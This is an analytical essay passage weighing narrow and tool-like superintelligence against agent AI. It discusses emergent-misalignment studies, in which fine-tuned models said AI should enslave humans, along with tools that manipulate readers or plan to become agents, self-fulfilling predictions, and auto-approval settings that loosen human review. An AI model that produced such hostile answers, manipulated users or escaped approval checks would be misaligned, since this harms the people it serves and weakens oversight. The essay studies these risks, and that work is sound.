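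Filtering works better for specialist facts than for a skill like persuasion, which a model can pick up from almost any novel or conversation. It also becomes less effective as a system becomes more intelligent, because one that can discover new medicines could presumably rediscover some of what its makers left out.

Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, proposes that laboratories deploy ordinary programs instead of their most powerful networks. The networks would write the programs, along with mathematical proofs that the programs do what people specified. In his team's tests, AI successfully produced such programs and proofs for 82 percent of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. A program made this way could be truly narrow. But somebody has to specify exactly what it should do, and nobody can yet define exactly what makes a diagnosis correct.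 The laboratory would also still have to contain the network that writes the programs.

Narrowness does little to prevent deliberate misuse. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported reversing the scoring of a drug-discovery system so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. With no plans and no knowledge of people, the system generated 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX.

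### When training on one task changes everything else

If Microsoft trained a general model further on medicine, the training could also change how the model behaves outside medicine. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and colleagues, describes a case in which the effects of further training spread well beyond the subject it covered.

Researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and the assistant supplies insecure code without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model a selected set of eight open-ended questions on other subjects. It gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on security.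 The code was equally flawed, so the model had apparently learned something from the deception and applied it beyond programming. An extended version, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported rates of up to 50 percent.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues got the same effect by training models on subtly bad medical advice, among other things. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they report that the models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions as much as 40 percent of the time. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), some of the same researchers report that a model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming harmful on other subjects, but only if the training also penalises changes in its behaviour there. Without the penalty, training favoured harmful behaviour in general, which was more stable and took a smaller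 change to the model.

These experiments used deliberately harmful examples. Real medical records contain mistakes too, but far fewer, and nothing here suggests that training on good medical data makes a model hostile. OpenAI researchers also found that a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the effect. But the experiments do undermine the assumption that a model's conduct in one subject is separate from its conduct in others. A developer who specialises a general model still has to test it far outside the speciality, so specialising saves less than expected.

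### How much breadth the work needs

General models have taken over much of the work in mathematics that calls for ideas, even though the field should suit specialised systems better than almost any other, since it is self-contained and its answers can be checked. In 2024 Google DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but people first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of six in ordinary language within the time allowed to human contestants. Specialised systems remain useful for checking proofs. In early 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro, a general model, supplied an argument for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Aristotle, a system built for formal mathematics,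 turned it into a proof that a computer could check.

Medicine is much less self-contained. Nori and colleagues attribute their results to breadth, writing that the leading models combine a generalist's range with specialists' depth. Some of their cases also require knowledge from outside medicine. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had been drinking hand sanitizer. Used alone, o3 treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer, the patient admitted drinking it, and the system reached the correct diagnosis for $795. Coming up with that question requires knowledge of what someone desperate for a drink might do in a hospital.

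Microsoft's aims have also become broader. According to Сизов, in October 2026 it defined medical superintelligence as the ability to outperform the strongest human-run health systems in both medical reasoning and coordinating care at every stage. Coordinating care requires an understanding of staff, budgets, insurers and frightened relatives. An AI system that ran an electricity grid or got a fusion plant built would similarly need to know about regulators, suppliers and local politics. Such systems would have much of the knowledge of people and institutions that confining them to one domain was supposed to withhold.

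Aguirre replies that people can supply the breadth. Physicists don't need an artificial nuclear physicist, he argues, because nuclear physicists already exist and would do better work with better tools. AlphaFold is evidence for his view, since biologists use it constantly even though it contains no information about hospitals or drug companies. He also suggests combining components, none of them close to AGI, into larger systems that people can monitor. For example, a general model of roughly human ability could interview a patient and pass the findings to a narrow system that is superhuman at reading scans. He admits that cures would come more slowly this way, which he calls "a real cost".

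This reply seems good for research, where experts are already present and much of the benefit comes from speeding up particular steps of their work. It is weaker for patient care. Suleyman wants world-class medical knowledge to be "available everywhere", but the places without it mostly have too few doctors to supply the breadth that a narrow tool lacks.

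## Would a superintelligent tool stay a tool?

Even if work in medicine or energy requires a system with broad knowledge, its makers could restrict what it does with that knowledge. For example, it might work out the best treatment and show it to a doctor, but do nothing more. Researchers call such a system tool AI, in contrast to agent AI, which pursues goals by choosing and taking its own actions. A pure tool would satisfy even the strictest version of Suleyman's limit on autonomy. People have argued since at least 2012 about whether such a tool would be safe and whether anyone would keep it a tool.

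### A map service for everything

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known case for tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), which explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend the institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky worked there on the safety of future AI. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. It plans routes far better than the driver could, but it has no goal that tricking the driver would serve.

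Karnofsky argues that tools and agents differ in one step of the program. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely consequences and other actions that score well. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, as he thought they could in nearly all modern software, they can leave the execution out.

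He also answered the objection that a tool would have to act to gather data. The tool could treat its data as fixed, he wrote, and explain what further data would help. Over time, people could let it skip particular reviews that had proved unnecessary. A tool could also help improve AI, if the process stopped after a set number of rounds and produced another tool. Suleyman's essay contains no such stopping rule.

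Letting the system skip reviews can gradually turn it from a tool into an agent. One commenter on Karnofsky's post, a system administrator, said that people in that job usually write a program to answer a question and, once it does so reliably, give it the power to act with as little human input as possible. Each step is reasonable given the program's record.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Yudkowsky allowed that a tool might turn out to be the best design, but denied that making one safe would be simple. He argued that a general-purpose planner could never check all possible actions, so it would need shortcuts. Its answers would then depend on what the shortcuts made easy to find as well as on the goal. It would also have to model the world, work out what the user wants and explain its plan. Karnofsky had sketched a program in which each of these parts was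 a single unexplained command, and Yudkowsky thought much of the danger lay in those parts.

It is hard for a system to explain its plans in a way people can understand. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only with a tree of billions of positions. If a system proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody could tell by reading it that the protein would fold as predicted. If the designers then reward the system for plans that people find understandable, it has to predict how its words will affect the reader. In an example that Yudkowsky took from a forum commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that he will certainly die soon, and he despairs and takes his own life, which meets his request by ending the disease at no cost.

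Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, suggested a partial remedy in *Superintelligence 16*. Designers could have the system search for a plan that would work if people followed it, instead of searching for the words that would have the best effect. Suppose a harsh treatment cures 90 percent of the patients who take it, but only 10 percent would agree to it. A mild one cures 60 percent, and 90 percent would agree. A system that scores plans by what happens when patients follow them recommends the harsh treatment. A system that scores its own messages by the number of patients cured recommends the mild one, because that would cure 54 percent of all patients instead of 9 percent. The second system also scores higher if it makes either treatment sound better than it is. Grace's rule removes that incentive, although a person could still overlook a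 harmful detail in the plan.

Stuart Armstrong described another problem in *Tools want to become agents*. A good plan uses the most effective resources its user has, and one of those is the AI itself. So for almost any goal, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This may not be obvious from the plan, which could be a complicated scheme that happens to have this effect. The system could propose such a plan without any desire for freedom if its scoring rule rated the plan highly.

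These arguments show that leaving out the last step doesn't remove every danger, but it still helps. A person who has read a plan can reject it, ask for another or get a second opinion, and it is too late for any of that once an agent has acted.

Language models have since provided some evidence for both sides. For several years they were very general but did little except answer questions, which fits Karnofsky's expectation that general AI could run as a tool. But it then took developers little work to turn the same kind of model into agents, mostly by training it further and running it in a loop with access to other software.

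### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014) summarises the three other types of advanced AI that Bostrom's book compares with tools. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. In a hospital, an oracle would list the patients who most need a bed, a genie would rearrange the ward on request, and a sovereign would run the hospital. A tool might produce the same list as the oracle, but it isn't designed to pursue goals, whereas an oracle can be an agent that its builders allow only to answer questions.

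Bostrom thinks the types differ little in what they could ultimately do, because each could more or less imitate the others. The difference between genies and sovereigns is especially small. A genie commanded to "keep this hospital running well" would make thousands of decisions over years of work. A restriction on autonomy therefore has to require commands and limit how much each one can cover.

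Bostrom also doesn't assume that a tool is always the safest choice. His *Superintelligence* (2014) points out that an explicit agent could be more predictable if its builders kept its values separate from its beliefs, because inspectors would then know where to look for its goals. This is a fair point about a carefully designed agent, but it gives little reassurance about current ones, because training a neural network does not produce a separate list of goals that anyone can read.

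### Why agents might win

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argues on economic and technical grounds that agents will displace tools even if everyone agrees that tools are safer.

The economic part is that a tool has to wait for a person. Yudkowsky had already observed that drivers don't approve each change in their car's fuel mix, and that trading programs place orders faster than anyone could read them. The delay depends on how often a person must step in. Suppose a job takes 200 one-minute steps, or a little over three hours. If somebody spends five minutes approving every step, the approvals add almost 17 hours. If only ten steps could do serious harm and only those need approval, the approvals add 50 minutes. So restrictions on autonomy need not ruin a product, but somebody has to know in advance which steps could do serious harm.

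That is often difficult, which is partly why people want agents. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) argues that solving a problem includes finding the intermediate goals, which a user may be unable to specify beforehand. It is easier to state the result and leave the rest to the system.

In the technical part, Branwen argues that agents also become more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from, how long to compute and which experiments to run. Suppose a program must find the dose, between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, at which a drug starts to kill cells in a dish. If it tests doses at random, it needs on the order of a thousand tests to find that dose to the nearest milligram. If it can choose each dose, it can halve the remaining range every time and finish in ten. For simple problems like this one, the number of examples needed for an error rate of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to log(1/ε).

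Branwen's main example is AlphaGo. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, as a tool would. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that no person had reached. He adds that a tool trained only on expert behaviour can also be dangerous, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and their records therefore contain few examples of what to do after one.

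Branwen's technical argument is weaker than his economic one because he uses "agent" very broadly. A program that picks the next image to study acts, in his sense, but it isn't dangerous, and neither was AlphaGo's exploration of a simulated board. In the drug example, the program could propose ten doses for a chemist to approve, which would keep nearly all of the benefit. His argument is most convincing for work such as managing a hospital, where simulations are crude and a system may be able to improve only by trying things out on real people.

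### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler accepts that AI will become superhuman at almost everything but denies that this requires a general agent. He expects a growing collection of AI services, each performing a task. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do everything a general agent could. It would include agents, but as products that people order for particular jobs.

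Drexler uses translation as an example. Extensive knowledge of psychology, history and engineering would improve a translation system's work. But its task starts with one text and ends with another, and if its developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, it will use its computing power to translate. It has no reason to acquire resources or protect itself, because doing so would not improve the translation it is working on. Drexler argues that instrumental convergence applies mainly to open-ended goals about the distant future.

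This gives Suleyman a better defence than the one in his essay. A system confined to one domain would lack the broad knowledge that useful work needs. On Drexler's view, a system can know as much as the job requires, so long as each task is bounded and the system stops when it is done. He applies the same idea to self-improvement. Stable systems would build and test other stable systems, and none of them would need to rewrite itself.

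Drexler warns that the services could empower bad actors or help someone build a dangerous agent, and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in a collection of services need more study. He also warns that competition may favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing. This last warning applies to Microsoft's plan for a companion for everyone, because training a companion on whether users like its replies rewards it for its effect on them.

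Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, responded sceptically to Drexler's "comprehensive AI services" in *Comments on CAIS* (2019). He later argued that some work doesn't divide easily into tasks that developers can train separately. Running a company takes years, provides few examples to learn from and mixes many skills. An AI chief executive would probably have to apply what it had learned elsewhere, as human executives do, which would make it look much more like a general agent. Drexler answers that competition gives companies little incentive to hand over strategic decisions. A merger, unlike a trade on an exchange, can wait a day for the board. That seems right for the largest decisions, but it doesn't cover the many smaller ones that add up to a strategy.

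### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) contains the most developed recent plan for a superintelligent tool. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, wrote the paper with Michael Cohen, Damiano Fornasiere and other colleagues. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without having goals in it.

The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data and assigns each a probability. An inference machine then uses the theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Suppose the world model assigns a 70 percent probability to the theory that a patient's fever is a reaction to a drug, and 30 percent to the theory that it comes from an infection. Stopping the drug has a 90 percent chance of ending the fever in the first case and a 10 percent chance in the second. The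 system would report a 66 percent chance (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) that stopping the drug would end the fever. It would not recommend stopping the drug, because it has no preference about whether the patient recovers.

Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents that other people build. Before an agent acted, the system would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. Considering several theories makes the estimate more cautious. If one plausible theory predicts disaster, the estimate stays high even when the most likely theory predicts none.

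Anyone with access to such a system could turn it back into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carrying it out and reporting what happened. In 2012, another commenter on Karnofsky's post described a risk in prediction itself. If a powerful system is designed to make accurate predictions and can account for people reading them, it may favour self-fulfilling ones. Designers could ask it to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer, but that would be less useful for questions where the answer changes what people do. No computer can consider every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the calculation, and its makers would need evidence that training had not given it goals as a side effect.

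Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 with about $30 million to build Scientist AI. Its funders included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had debated tool AI with Karnofsky in 2011. In January 2026 LawZero announced a board that included the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Bengio told Fortune that LawZero's research had made him much more optimistic about a technical solution. But $30 million is very little compared with what the leading laboratories spend on computing, so LawZero seems more likely to influence the field by supplying guardrails for their agents than by replacing those agents.

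### Microsoft's agents

Microsoft isn't building pure tools. Microsoft AI advertises MAI-Code-1.1-Flash as a "lightweight, agentic model" built into GitHub Copilot and the code editor VS Code. A coding agent is a genie in Bostrom's terms, because it typically edits files, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again until the program works, and then a developer reviews the result.

The developer can also loosen the restrictions. VS Code normally requires approval before an agent runs a command, but since 2025 it has offered a setting that approves commands automatically. Turning on this setting repeats the system administrator's progression from tool to agent.

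In a Financial Times interview in February 2026, Suleyman predicted that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most of the tasks that lawyers, accountants and project managers do at a computer. That seems hard to achieve if a person must approve each action. If a lawyer must check every clause, for example, AI has sped up the task but has not fully automated it.

Suleyman could reply that restrictions should depend on how capable a system is. A lightweight coding model can do limited damage, so a company might reasonably give it freedom that it would deny to a superintelligence. This policy is coherent and probably sensible. But the most capable system is also the one whose work people are least able to check and whose time is most valuable, so Microsoft would be imposing the tightest restrictions where it has the most to lose from them. The phrase "real restrictions on autonomy"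 would mean more if Microsoft published which actions need approval at each level of capability, and whether customers may switch the approvals off.

### Could companies agree to hold back?

Suleyman concedes much of Branwen's economic argument. He writes that less safe models of superintelligence may be able to develop faster and "operate more freely", and calls this a collective action problem, in which each company does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

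Suppose two companies each earn 8 if both restrict their agents. If neither does, accidents hurt the whole industry and each earns 5. If only one company lifts its restrictions, it earns 10 and its rival earns 2. Each company therefore earns more by lifting its restrictions, whatever its rival does. It earns 10 instead of 8 if the rival keeps its restrictions, and 5 instead of 2 if the rival lifts them. So both companies lift their restrictions and earn 5 each.

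An enforceable agreement changes the incentives. If the penalty for cheating is 5 and inspectors catch it with probability *q*, a company whose rival complies would earn 10 − 5*q* on average by cheating. It would earn more by complying if *q* is above 40 percent. So Branwen's prediction depends on the rules under which companies compete, and his essay doesn't show that those rules are fixed. Karnofsky reached a similar conclusion in 2012, when he wrote that if people are likely to build agents in a race for power, the appropriate response is security measures that stop them from launching unsafe ones.

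In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk were calling for slower AI development. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also welcomed "deliberate pacing" when the company published its draft code of conduct that month, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). However, welcoming a slower pace commits Microsoft to very little.

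OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November 2026. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits would change over time. The Next Web reported that the suggested measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

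A limit of this kind would fit Suleyman's plan, because Microsoft would no longer have to choose between restraint and keeping up with competitors. But perplexity is a poor measure of autonomy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that capping it would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning. This training, by trial and reward, turns a model that predicts text into one that acts. A cap on perplexity alone could therefore slow work on better tools while companies kept competing to build better agents.

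Negotiators could add a limit on autonomy, such as the longest task an agent may carry out before a person reviews its work. Outsiders could test whether products on sale complied, but they would find it much harder to check the agents that laboratories use in their own research.
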